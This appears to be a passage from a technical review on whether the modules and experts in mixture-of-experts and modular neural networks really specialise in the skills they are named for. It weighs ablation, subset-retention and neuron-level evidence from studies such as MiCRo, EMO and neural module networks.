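The strongest version of this view is that training can concentrate a function in one module if the designers arrange for it. Where a model's own modules mix functions, a function may still sit in a smaller unit, such as a set of neurons, that a researcher can find and remove. Few researchers would defend the broader claim that every named module does the job its name suggests. In Command A+, most of the expert families that Salomone and colleagues labelled failed their ablation test.

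### Four experts named after brain networks

The four copies of each layer in MiCRo start out identical, so any difference between its Logic and Social experts comes from the training that follows. AlKhamissi and colleagues train the model in three stages:

1. They train only the experts, on the 3,055 worked examples that GPT-4o had labelled.
2. They freeze the experts and train the router on the same examples, so that it learns which expert to choose.
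3. They train the whole model on about 939,000 examples from Tülu 3, a general dataset of instructions and answers. Nothing in this stage obliges a token to go to the expert with the matching name.

In the version built on a Llama model with one billion parameters, the specialisation lasted through the third stage. The share of tokens that went to each expert barely changed from one checkpoint to the next, even though the third stage has about 300 times as many examples as the first and could easily have erased the specialisation.

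The categories are broader than their names suggest. The Logic examples cover mathematics, formal logic and physics. The World examples cover biology, chemistry, common sense about everyday objects, and questions about space and time. The researchers collected no examples for the Language expert, which learned from phrases in the other answers that GPT-4o judged to be linguistic.

The router's choices, which are evidence only of when each expert is active, fit the names fairly well. On questions and answers that GPT-5 wrote for the purpose, the Language expert handled the early layers, then arithmetic went mostly to Logic and social situations mostly to Social. A more independent check used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated in an unrelated study. The more a sentence was about somebody's mental state, the more probability the router gave to Social. Ratings for physical objects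 and places correlated with the probability given to World, and ratings for grammar and plausibility with the probability given to Language, though mainly in the early layers.

To test whether the model needs each expert, the researchers masked one expert at a time. Users can do the same in their online demo, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, and the disabled expert's tokens go to the other three. MiCRo runs only one expert per token, so the router's next choice does all of that layer's work for the token, and masking therefore also tests how well other experts can substitute for the masked one. Zeroing an expert's output would make little sense here, because each expert is a complete layer and nothing about the token would reach the next layer.

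Removing the Logic module greatly lowers scores on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), in both the one-billion- and three-billion-parameter versions. Removing the Social module slightly raises scores on both benchmarks. AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote on an earlier project page that removing the Language module causes a substantial drop on every benchmark.

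They plot the drops as bars and don't tabulate them, but the intact models' scores limit how large the drops can be. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for MiCRo and for two baselines trained on the same data. One is an ordinary model without modules. The other has four copies of each layer, like MiCRo, but its copies aren't matched to skills. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

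| Intact model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, no modules | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| 1B, four unlabelled copies | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| 1B, MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| 3B, no modules | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| 3B, four unlabelled copies | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| 3B, MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

The small version of MiCRo solves only 4.6% of the MATH problems, so an ablation can lower its score by at most 4.6 points. GSM8K is a more informative test because the small version can lose up to 34.7 points on it, and the larger version up to 57.2. On MMLU, the small version scores only about six points above random guessing among four options, so we can learn little from an ablation that leaves that score unchanged.

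The table also shows that matching experts to skills during training helped, at least in mathematics. MiCRo beats the unlabelled copies on GSM8K by 4.2 points in the small version and 5.6 in the large one. The model with no modules does slightly better still, so MiCRo's specialisation gives about the same ability as that model, but in modules that a researcher can examine separately.

### How far MiCRo's labels hold

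On a mathematics problem, Logic processes many of the tokens and Social processes few, so masking Logic disturbs far more of the computation. This could explain most of the size of the contrast between them. It doesn't explain why masking Logic lowers performance at all, because the rerouted tokens still pass through a complete, trained layer. If the four experts had stayed as alike as they were at the start, rerouting the tokens would have done almost no harm, however many there were.

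The slight gain from removing Social has a similar explanation. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that less relevant experts sometimes interfere with more relevant ones. Because each token goes to only one expert, this means the router sometimes sends a token from a mathematics problem to Social when another expert would have handled it better. The Social expert may still perform the function it is named for well, and the gain may come from avoiding these routing errors.

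The Language expert is harder to judge because removing it harms everything, including mathematics. The project describes the expert as modelled on the brain's language network, which is not involved in mathematics in people. But the model has to process the words of a word problem before it can calculate anything, so the expert can still deserve its name. The layer-by-layer routing supports this reading, because tokens tend to go through Language in the early layers and move to the other experts later. However, the expert fails a test of selectivity, and the same results would also fit the label "early processing".

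Mathematics benchmarks can't test the reverse half of a double dissociation, so the researchers turned to MMLU and BBH, whose many subtasks GPT-4o sorted into four groups to match the four experts. Some groups depended on distinct experts, but others, particularly in BBH, relied on several. This might be a failure of specialisation, or BBH problems might just require more than one skill.

GPT-4o labelled the phrases used to train the experts and sorted the test questions, so the experts and the tests rely on the same model's distinction between logic and world knowledge. The agreement isn't circular, because GPT-4o did not determine how much a score fell after an ablation. But sorting the same questions differently could change which skills each expert appears to carry.

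The language localizer mostly picked out units in the Language expert, and a localizer for demanding problem-solving mostly picked out units in Logic, but the localizer for reasoning about other minds did not pick out Social. AlKhamissi and colleagues blame the small number of stories in that localizer, which is plausible given how poorly it did when Jamaa and colleagues tested it on other models. Social has the weakest support of the four experts. The evidence for its name is mainly routing, the correlation with ratings of mental states, and a few demonstrations in which the researchers kept only Language and one other expert. In those demonstrations, replies without Social were logically coherent but lacked empathy.

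The scores published for MiCRo "with ablation" on the MMLU and BBH subtasks are biased upward. AlKhamissi and colleagues define "with ablation" as the best performance from removing at most one expert. They describe no separate set of questions for choosing which expert to remove, so they evidently chose it by looking at the test scores themselves. The intact model is one of the candidates, so the reported figure can never be lower than the intact score. If removing any of the four experts had no real effect and only added random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five candidates would still beat the intact model by about one point on average. The unlabelled copies were treated the same way, which makes the comparison with them fairer, but the ordinary model has no experts to remove, so its scores get no such boost. This bias doesn't affect the drop on GSM8K after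 removing Logic, because there the researchers chose the expert by its name.

How the modules were built also mattered. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a version in the usual MoE style, with four feed-forward networks per layer and shared attention. Under the same curriculum, the routing specialised as intended with a one-billion-parameter Llama base, but not with a three-billion Llama base or a 1.7-billion SmolLM2 base. In two smaller SmolLM2 models, the router often sent tokens to the Language expert whatever the subject. Giving each expert its own attention fixed the problem at three billion parameters, but they have not shown that it works beyond that. So even a curriculum designed to make modules match their names can fail, and checking takes little compute compared with training.

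### Training experts to work in groups

Unlike MiCRo, EMO doesn't need anyone to decide in advance what the skills are. Because the tokens in one document usually concern one subject, Wang and colleagues used document boundaries as the only hint about which tokens belong together.

The method changes how the router works during training. In an ordinary MoE model, each token picks its own experts independently of the rest of the document. In EMO, the router first computes the probabilities $p_t$ over experts for every token $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens. It then averages them and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest average, which form the document's pool:

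$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Every token in the document must pick its experts from this pool, and the router rescales the probabilities inside the pool to add up to one. With a pool of 32, a chemistry article and a film review can each use 32 of the model's 128 experts per layer, and each token still uses only 8. The model is not given labels for which documents are about chemistry, but if the same pool keeps being used for chemistry articles, training can push its experts to become good at chemistry together.

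Two training details made this work. MoE training normally includes a penalty for using experts unevenly. When the penalty is computed over only a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens to spread across many experts, which the pool is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues therefore computed the penalty over many documents at once, so that different documents could balance one another. They also drew the pool size at random for each document, because a model trained with one fixed size did badly when they later kept a subset of a different size.

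EMO and a standard MoE model with the same architecture were trained on the same trillion tokens. Both have 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for each token. With all experts available, the two models perform similarly. EMO scores 42.8% on MMLU against the standard model's 42.4%, and 12.0% on GSM8K against 13.9%.

The test of modularity is to throw most of the experts away. For each subject, such as physics or history, the researchers ran a few sample questions through the model and ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing probability. They kept the top of the ranking, discarded the rest and ran the benchmark without any further training. Across the subjects of MMLU and a harder version called MMLU-Pro, the approximate losses were:

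| Experts kept in each layer | Loss in EMO | Loss in the standard MoE |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 12.5% | 3 points | 15 points |

A 15-point loss from an MMLU score of about 42% leaves about 27%, roughly two points above the 25% expected from guessing. So with an eighth of its experts, the standard model has lost nearly everything the benchmark can measure, while EMO has kept most of it.

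Wang and colleagues tested whether a better choice of experts would help the standard model, using Easy-EP, a selection method from earlier work on pruning that needs more computation. It helped while the subsets were large, but the score still fell steeply as they shrank. In EMO, Easy-EP and their original method did about equally well. Random subsets of EMO's experts quickly fell towards chance as they got smaller, which rules out that the experts are so alike that any 16 or 32 of them would do.

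A random subset is a weaker control than another subject's subset, though, because the experts chosen for physics might beat random ones by including experts that the model uses for everything. Some evidence from routing makes this explanation less likely. The researchers sorted documents into 24 subject areas and compared how much each area used each expert. In the standard model, most pairs of areas had usage patterns with a similarity above 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. In EMO the similarities were below 0.4, especially in the later layers. If general-purpose experts dominated every subset, the patterns would be more alike. Running physics questions on the history subset would test this more directly.

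### What a subset can and cannot show

Removing experts and keeping only some of them can look like the same operation, since both switch experts off, but they answer different questions. Ablation tests whether a module is necessary, meaning that the model can't do the task without it. Retention tests whether a module is sufficient, meaning that the model can do the task without the other modules. Write $U$ for all of the experts, $S$ for the labelled ones and $A(K)$ for the accuracy on the labelled skill when only the experts in $K$ are available. Then

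$$\text{loss without } S = A(U) - A(U \setminus S), \qquad \text{loss with only } S = A(U) - A(S)$$

The labelled experts are necessary if the loss on the left is large, and sufficient if the loss on the right is small. Two invented systems, each with two experts, show that neither property implies the other. The figures are percentages of arithmetic questions answered correctly.

| System | Only expert 1 | Only expert 2 | Both |
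|---|---|---|---|
| The experts are duplicates | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| One expert reads the problem, the other calculates | 40 | 40 | 80 |

In the system with duplicates, either expert is sufficient and neither is necessary. Removing expert 1 would have no effect, so researchers might conclude that it has nothing to do with arithmetic. In the system where the experts divide the work, both are necessary. Removing expert 1 would lower the score by 40 points, so researchers might call it "the arithmetic expert", although it can't do arithmetic alone.

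Whether sufficiency or necessity matters depends on how the label will be used. An engineer who wants to run only the mathematical part of a model on a small machine needs that part to be sufficient on its own, and EMO's results are direct evidence of sufficiency. Wang and colleagues also suggest switching off the experts associated with gambling or adult content in applications for children, or restricting access to biomedical ones. For that, the experts would have to be necessary for handling those subjects. A quarter of the experts can handle biology nearly as well as the full model, but the other three quarters might be able to handle it too.

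A subset of experts is also sufficient only in combination with the parts of the model that stay in place. Every EMO subset keeps all the attention layers, along with any knowledge of the subject they hold. The 32 experts kept for physics are sufficient when combined with those layers. That is enough for the engineer, but it doesn't show that these experts hold all of the model's knowledge of physics.

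The researchers also took a subset of 32 experts out of EMO, trained it further on its own and put it back in the full model in place of the original 32. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the retrained subset did on its own. Perhaps, with all 128 experts available again, the router sent some tokens to experts that had not received the extra training. Even so, the subset could be removed, improved separately and put back with part of the gain preserved, much as a module would.

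EMO's groups have no predefined names and were labelled only after training. Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by the experts that processed them and had Claude Code describe the clusters. EMO's clusters were about topics such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections, while the standard model's were about prepositions, proper names and definite articles. The standard model's clusters don't help someone who wants to keep only the experts for physics, since physics texts contain those kinds of words too.

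### Sets of neurons across expert boundaries

Another explanation for the standard model's collapse is that the expert is the wrong unit. A feed-forward expert consists of many neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the expert's output. If the neurons that matter for mathematics are scattered over many experts, alongside neurons for other things, no small set of experts will contain them all.

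Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this idea on six MoE models. They scored each neuron $i$ by the total size of what it adds to the layer's output over a body of text:

$$I_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $p(t)$ is the gate weight of its expert (zero if the expert doesn't run), and $\lVert w_i \rVert$ is the length of the neuron's fixed vector. If a neuron's activation is 3, its expert's gate weight is 0.5 and its vector has length 2, it contributes $3 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 3$ at that token. For each kind of text, the researchers took the highest-scoring neurons in every layer, whichever expert they belonged to. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as open questions and as multiple choice,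 plus code.

To test whether a set of neurons reflected its subject or only the documents used to build it, they split each group of documents in half and built a set from each half. When each set contained 6.25% of the neurons, the two sets from the same group shared 58–74% of their neurons, while sets from different groups shared 15–24%. Two random sets of that size would share about 6%.

Some of that agreement could arise just because both halves use the same experts. Zhou and colleagues checked this by drawing neurons at random while keeping the number from each expert fixed. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than this baseline, so the two halves agreed about which neurons mattered inside an expert, which can't be learned from the router.

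The same data help to explain why people disagree about experts. For each group of texts, 13–23% of the experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons specific to that group, and together they held 66–83% of those neurons. These experts also received a larger share of their own group's tokens than of other groups', by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. But they usually contained neurons for other subjects as well, so calling one of them "the medicine expert" would be partly right. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) is more optimistic about the expert as a unit and suggests that MoE models are inherently interpretable at that level. That view is compatible with these data if "interpretable" means that an expert has a recognisable main job, but much less so if it means that the expert does only that job.

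Labels on neurons also seem fairly durable after pretraining. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive checkpoints. The correlation between neighbouring rankings was 0.84–0.94 during pretraining and more than 0.99 during the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Rankings of whole experts were comparatively stable even while the neurons inside them were still changing rank.

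Scoring neurons by the size of their contribution is a refined way to measure activity, but it doesn't show that the model needs them. Zhou and colleagues tested this by ablating each domain's top neurons, and found that the models rely on them. That alone doesn't justify a label such as "code neurons", because on average only 28–40% of the neurons in a domain's set belonged to that set alone. The rest also ranked near the top for at least one other domain. Removing the whole code set therefore removes many neurons that the model uses for other things, and a collapse in code scores could come from general damage. As with experts, a fair control would remove parts that the model uses about as much, and the obvious candidates are the top neurons for another domain.

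Sets built from open questions and from multiple-choice questions on the same kind of content shared only 35% of their neurons on average, while sets built from two halves of the questions in the same format shared 61–67%. Some of the neurons in an apparent medicine set are therefore specific to answering medical questions with a letter.

### Specialised neurons in models without named modules

The broadest evidence for selectivity comes from models that nobody had divided into named parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues, tests six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. As in MiCRo, each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain, but the correspondence played no part in training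 these models.

Every task consists of pairs of inputs that differ slightly and have different correct answers. One pair asks for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In another, a calm lake becomes a ploughed field, so that the surface absorbs sunlight instead of reflecting it. For each neuron, Han and colleagues estimate how much it contributes to the difference, using a method called attribution patching:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{alternative}} - a_{\text{original}}) \times \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}$$

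In this formula, $a$ is the neuron's activation on each version, and $\ell$ is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative one. The derivative measures how much $\ell$ changes when the activation changes a little. If a neuron's activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 between the two versions and the derivative is 0.4, putting the alternative value into the original run should lower the preference by about $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. The method estimates the effect of every neuron without a separate run for each, but it treats the network as linear, so the estimates need checking.

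The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

They then checked the estimates by ablation. For every ordered pair of tasks, 2,070 in all, they found the top neurons for one task and replaced those neurons' activations while the model did the other task. This is a stiffer test than ablating a task's own neurons, which might be important only for the wording of that task. The average falls in accuracy were:

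| Source of the ablated neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

These figures avoid two of the weaknesses in the evidence from MiCRo. Each domain's neurons act as a control for the others, because the sets are equal in size and come from the same selection procedure, so each matters a great deal to some domain. The dissociation also holds for every domain, so no domain is simply more fragile than the rest. The social label is again the weakest, as its neurons have a smaller effect on their own domain than any other set has on its own.

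Removing the language neurons leaves reasoning almost untouched, but removing MiCRo's Language expert harms everything. When Han and colleagues read the models' answers after removing the language neurons, they found grammatical errors in largely sound reasoning. After the neurons for physical reasoning were removed, the models wrote fluent sentences that reached wrong conclusions. MiCRo probably differs because its Language expert is a complete layer that does most of the early processing, whereas 0.1% of a model's neurons can be specific to something as narrow as making a verb agree with its subject.

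The most worrying alternative explanation is that the neurons might respond to vocabulary and have little to do with the reasoning, since social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues looked at GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but couldn't do the reasoning tasks better than chance. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is decent evidence that the finer division depends on being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many other ways. The researchers also controlled for how similar the prompts were in meaning, and the overlap between neurons still carried information about the domains.

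The replacement values could also have exaggerated the damage. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on the alternative version of the problem, which has a different correct answer, so part of the harm may be what Li and Janson call spoofing. But the results were similar with zero and mean ablation, and with sets of neurons both smaller and much larger than 0.1%.

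A harder problem is that some tasks within a domain are closely related. Several are arithmetic problems in different formats, so a set of neurons for adding numbers will affect them all. That raises the within-domain average without showing that a set of neurons for formal reasoning exists. In the overlap data, at least, the effect extends beyond closely related tasks, since mathematics and code shared substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning did.

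Sets of neurons like these cannot be loaded or unloaded as a part of the network, so they are not modules in the structural sense. The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so removing a whole feed-forward block there would damage several kinds of reasoning together. This may be why Li and Subramani found selectivity in circuits of single neurons but almost none in circuits made largely of whole feed-forward blocks.

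## The case that a modular design does not guarantee specialised modules

MiCRo and EMO both needed special training to make their modules specialise, and in some versions of MiCRo even that failed. On the second view of the evidence, this is expected, because ordinary training rewards a network only for its final answer. A module named "find" therefore doesn't have to learn to find things, as long as the network's answers are right.

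### Right answers from the wrong steps

Neural module networks make the problem easy to see because people can read each module's output. A find module assigns a probability to each candidate region of a picture, and a person can mark the regions it should have picked. Subramanian and colleagues collected such marks for 536 examples from NLVR2, a dataset of sentences that are true or false of a pair of photographs, and for 215 DROP questions about passages of text. They call a network "module-wise faithful" if each module performs the operation it is named for. For this test, they gave the networks the correct programs so that parsing mistakes couldn't count against the modules.

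Take the sentence "All the dogs are black" and a picture of two dogs, only one of them black. The modules should do the following:

1. find[dogs] gives a high probability to both dogs.
2. filter[black] keeps only the black one.
3. The two count modules return 2 and 1.
4. The equal module compares 2 with 1, and the network answers "false".

A basic network, trained only on final answers, correctly answered "false" to a question of this kind, but its find module missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that find had taken over the job of filter. But if the counting step had received only the black dog, both counts should have been 1 and the answer should have been "true". A later module probably made up for the missing dog. This was most likely count, which in its most flexible design receives image features as well as the probabilities from find and filter.

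The researchers scored each module by comparing the boxes it chose with the boxes people had drawn. Precision is the share of chosen boxes that match a human-drawn one, recall is the share of human-drawn boxes that the module found, and F1 combines the two. The highest possible F1 was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from boxes that an object detector had proposed.

| Version of the visual network | Correct answers | Faithfulness (F1) |
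|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with each module limited to its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with find and filter pretrained instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version was also the least faithful. A count module with access to the picture can do the tasks meant for find and filter, so those two modules get little useful feedback from training. If count receives only the probabilities that the earlier modules produce, training has to make those probabilities better.

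The underlying language model mixes information between words, so its representation of "llamas" in a sentence about llamas eating also includes information about eating. The find[llamas] module then found no llamas, presumably because none of them were eating. Limiting each module to its own words also solved this problem. For the pretraining, the researchers used simpler questions, such as "Are there any red cars?", for which they knew the correct boxes.

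On DROP, training some modules on their own outputs reduced the mismatch with human annotations from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised accuracy slightly. Whether a module's name is accurate can also depend on which other modules exist. A question about the longest touchdown should run find[touchdown] and then pass the results to a module that picks the largest number. Without that second module, find has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself. With the sorting and comparison modules removed, the mismatch was 8.4.

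Whether a module performs the skill it is named for can also depend on the input. The find module scored 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins. Part of this gap is because small objects are hard to match with boxes, but "find" clearly describes what the module does with dogs better than what it does with safety pins.

Ablation would probably have missed the failure in the dogs example. Later modules depend on the find module, so removing it should lower accuracy whether it finds all the dogs or only the black ones. More faithful networks did not always generalise better. On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to do best on new kinds of program. On DROP, however, supervising the modules raised the score on unseen kinds of comparison from 32.3 to 78.3.

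### Collapse and specialisation when the right division is known

Human annotations record how people would divide a task, and a network might have a different division that works just as well. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this difficulty by generating data from known rules. In their simplest task, each example consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a code $c$ for one of $R$ rules. The correct output is

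$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

so each rule is a different way of weighting the two numbers. The network gets $R$ modules, and the obvious ideal is one module per rule.

They distinguish two ways to fall short of that ideal. Collapse means that some modules do too little. If all rules are equally common and $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the activation, they measure collapse as

$$C_{\text{avg}} = \frac{R}{R-1}\sum_{m=1}^{R}\max\left(0, \frac{1}{R} - p(m)\right), \qquad C_{\text{worst}} = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

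The average version adds up how far each module falls below its fair share, and the worst version looks only at the least used module. Poor specialisation means that the active module tells an observer little about which rule applies. One of their three measures for this is the inverse mutual information,

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R}$$

where $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between module and rule, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. (The other two measure the distance to the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules, and how well the use of modules follows changes in how common the rules are.) Lower is better for all of them. With four rules, three simple patterns give these values:

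| Pattern | $C_{\text{avg}}$ | $C_{\text{worst}}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every module handles every rule equally | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two modules handle one rule each, one handles two, one is idle | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |

Random routing produces the second pattern. It uses all the modules evenly, which might look healthy on a chart of expert usage, but no module specialises in a skill it could be named for.

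Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules and compared four designs: a single large network, an ordinary modular network that learned its routing from the whole input, a modular network that learned its routing from the rule code alone, and a modular network with ideal routing, in which each rule was assigned to its own module from the start. The network with ideal routing performed best in 61.4% of the experiments and the ordinary modular network in only 7.3%. As the number of rules grew, learned routing led to more collapse and poorer specialisation, and ideal routing helped more.

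The ordinary modular network could have represented the ideal solution, which was to route by the rule code and ignore the numbers, but training did not produce it. The same network still beat the single large one in 59.6% of direct comparisons, so an engineer who saw only that result might credit a division of labour that was mostly absent.

### Two modules that need to share one bit

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a network whose modules ought to specialise easily. It has two modules, each a recurrent network of 25 neurons that sees its own handwritten digit. The network must report one digit if their sum is even and the other if it is odd. Ideally, each module would recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

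The researchers varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules. A standard measure of structural modularity, $Q$, is then

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

which runs from 0 when every connection exists to 0.5 when there are none. They measured specialisation in three ways:

- Probing: train a separate classifier to read each digit from the state of one module.
- Ablation: train a classifier on both modules' states, then blank out one module and measure the damage to each digit.
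- Correlation: keep one digit the same, vary the other, and measure how similar the module's state remains.

Each method gives a score for every pair of module and digit, which Béna and Goodman rescale so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is the maximum. A module's specialisation $F^m$ is its score for digit 0 minus its score for digit 1, where 0 and 1 label the two positions. The network's specialisation is $|F^0 - F^1|/2$. Suppose a probe reads a module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 55%, where guessing would give 10%. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so the module's specialisation is 0.4. If the other module is its mirror image, the network also scores 0.4, even though the probe reads each module's own digit with 91% accuracy.

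All three measures showed only weak specialisation even at values of $Q$ above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum $Q$. At $Q = 0.4$, the network looks highly modular on a diagram, but about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction are in place. That is far more than are needed to exchange one bit, and each module can receive a good deal of information about the other's digit.

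Specialisation mainly required separable inputs and scarce resources. The inputs are not separable if the two digits are usually the same, because a module that can identify one can then usually identify the other. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections mattered most. When both modules received both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise both. A shared output layer also strengthened specialisation.

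A module's specialisation could change while the network was processing a single example. It fell as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate, so a module's name could be accurate at the first step and wrong at the third. The measures also missed one kind of specialisation. When the modules had separate outputs, one often controlled the decision while the other supplied context, which Béna and Goodman acknowledge is arguably a division of labour.

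### Why training mixes the jobs

Suppose a module should learn to recognise red things, but in its training pictures everything red also carries a Ferrari logo. Its output is $w_1 \times \text{red} + w_2 \times \text{logo}$, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the correct output for red things is 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how well its input correlates with the remaining error. The two inputs always occur together, so if both weights start at zero, they grow equally and each stops at 0.5. The module then gives the correct output for every training picture, but outputs only 0.5 for a red ball without a logo.

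*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) analyses a fuller version of this problem. In one of its datasets, an agent sees eight objects described by three features with two possible values each (size, shape and colour). Each object also has a unique position. Some of the outputs depend only on the features, while others are actions unique to each object. A specialised module would produce the first kind of output using the features alone. It could learn the rule from three suitable examples, whereas the full task requires all eight.

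A linear network with one hidden layer doesn't learn the features and the identities separately. It learns patterns, each of which links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. The strength of pattern $\alpha$ in the network after training time $t$ is

$$\pi_\alpha(t) = \frac{s_\alpha}{1 + \left(\frac{s_\alpha}{\pi_0} - 1\right)e^{-2\lambda_\alpha t/\tau}}, \qquad s_\alpha = \frac{\lambda_\alpha}{\delta_\alpha}$$

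Here $\pi_0$ is the starting strength, $s_\alpha$ is the final strength, $\delta_\alpha$ measures how much the inputs vary along the pattern, $\lambda_\alpha$ measures how strongly the pattern connects inputs to outputs, and $\tau$ sets the overall speed of learning. Each pattern grows from $\pi_0$ to $s_\alpha$, and patterns with a larger $\lambda_\alpha$ get there sooner. In a dataset that Jarvis and colleagues simulated, the formulas give values of about 1.24, 0.41 and 0.22. The pattern with the largest value contains both the rule for the features and the objects' identities, so the network can't learn one without some of the other.

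They prove that this happens to an undivided network on every dataset of this type. Giving each module its own outputs removes part of the mixing, but the module for the feature rule still uses the objects' identities if they are among its inputs. It specialises fully only if its inputs and outputs contain nothing unrelated to that rule. The designer therefore has to separate the information before training, which is hard with ordinary photographs or text.

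Even a tiny weight on the logo counts as a failure, so the theory doesn't show that names are usually far from the truth. But an experiment with a nonlinear image network suggests that the effect is large enough to matter. The network had to label three handwritten digits both individually and as one number from 0 to 999. When the two sets of labels shared hidden layers, learning the whole numbers interfered with labelling the individual digits. When each set had its own layers, the network generalised well to individual digits in new images.

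### Training with a random router

If an MoE model did well because its router had discovered natural subjects, a router that learned nothing should do much worse. In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) tested this on small models trained on Wikipedia in four languages. They compared a router that learned, one frozen at its random starting weights, and one given new random weights at every training step. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) ran a similar comparison on English web text. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

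| Router during training | Fan and colleagues | Mohamud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.9 | 26.7 |
| Random, then fixed | 9.8 | 27.0 |
| Random again at every step | 11.8 | 34.6 |
| No experts | 11.8 | 33.6 |

When routes change constantly, no expert receives a consistent kind of token, so every expert has to learn to handle all kinds. The benefit of having experts then disappears, even though these models run two experts per token and so do more computation than the models without experts. Stable routes restore the benefit, and whether the router learned them makes little difference.

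Fan and colleagues' result shows that a model can do well without a router that has learned which subject goes where, but it doesn't show that the experts were interchangeable. As they point out, a fixed random router can still send related tokens to the same expert, because the rest of the network can learn to produce vectors that the router will sort usefully. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar adaptation in attention, where learned gates reached a perplexity of 48.7, only slightly better than the 49.8 reached with frozen random gates. Random routing did worse on a small arithmetic task in *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026). All five networks with learned routing reached the solution, while four of the five with fixed random routing did, and they typically took more than twice as long.

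Fan and colleagues also sent each language to its own expert, so the experts' names were accurate by design. This gave a perplexity of 11.7. A learned router that also made one choice for the whole network reached 11.6 without separating the languages, so routing by language offered no advantage that training could have discovered.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, offer a likely reason. They used eight languages with different scripts and built a reference router that reserved four experts for each language. Routing every token by its language gave the worst results. But when they applied the rule only to the half of tokens easiest to assign to a language, and let shared tokens such as digits and punctuation go to any expert, the reference router beat every learned router they tested. Language names can therefore describe a good division of labour among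 experts, but only for some tokens, and ordinary training doesn't fully find that division.

### Larger models and newer training methods

One could object that most of these networks are tiny or old, and that newer training methods add the pressure to specialise that they lacked, as MiCRo does with labelled examples and EMO with shared pools of experts. Specialisation can also emerge without such measures. In the image classifiers of *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), most experts came to handle mainly one or two classes under ordinary load balancing. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that, for data made of distinct clusters, training can lead a router to send each cluster to suitable experts with high probability. These cases fit Béna and Goodman's finding that separable inputs help modules specialise. They show that modules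 can specialise by themselves, but not that a modular design guarantees they will.

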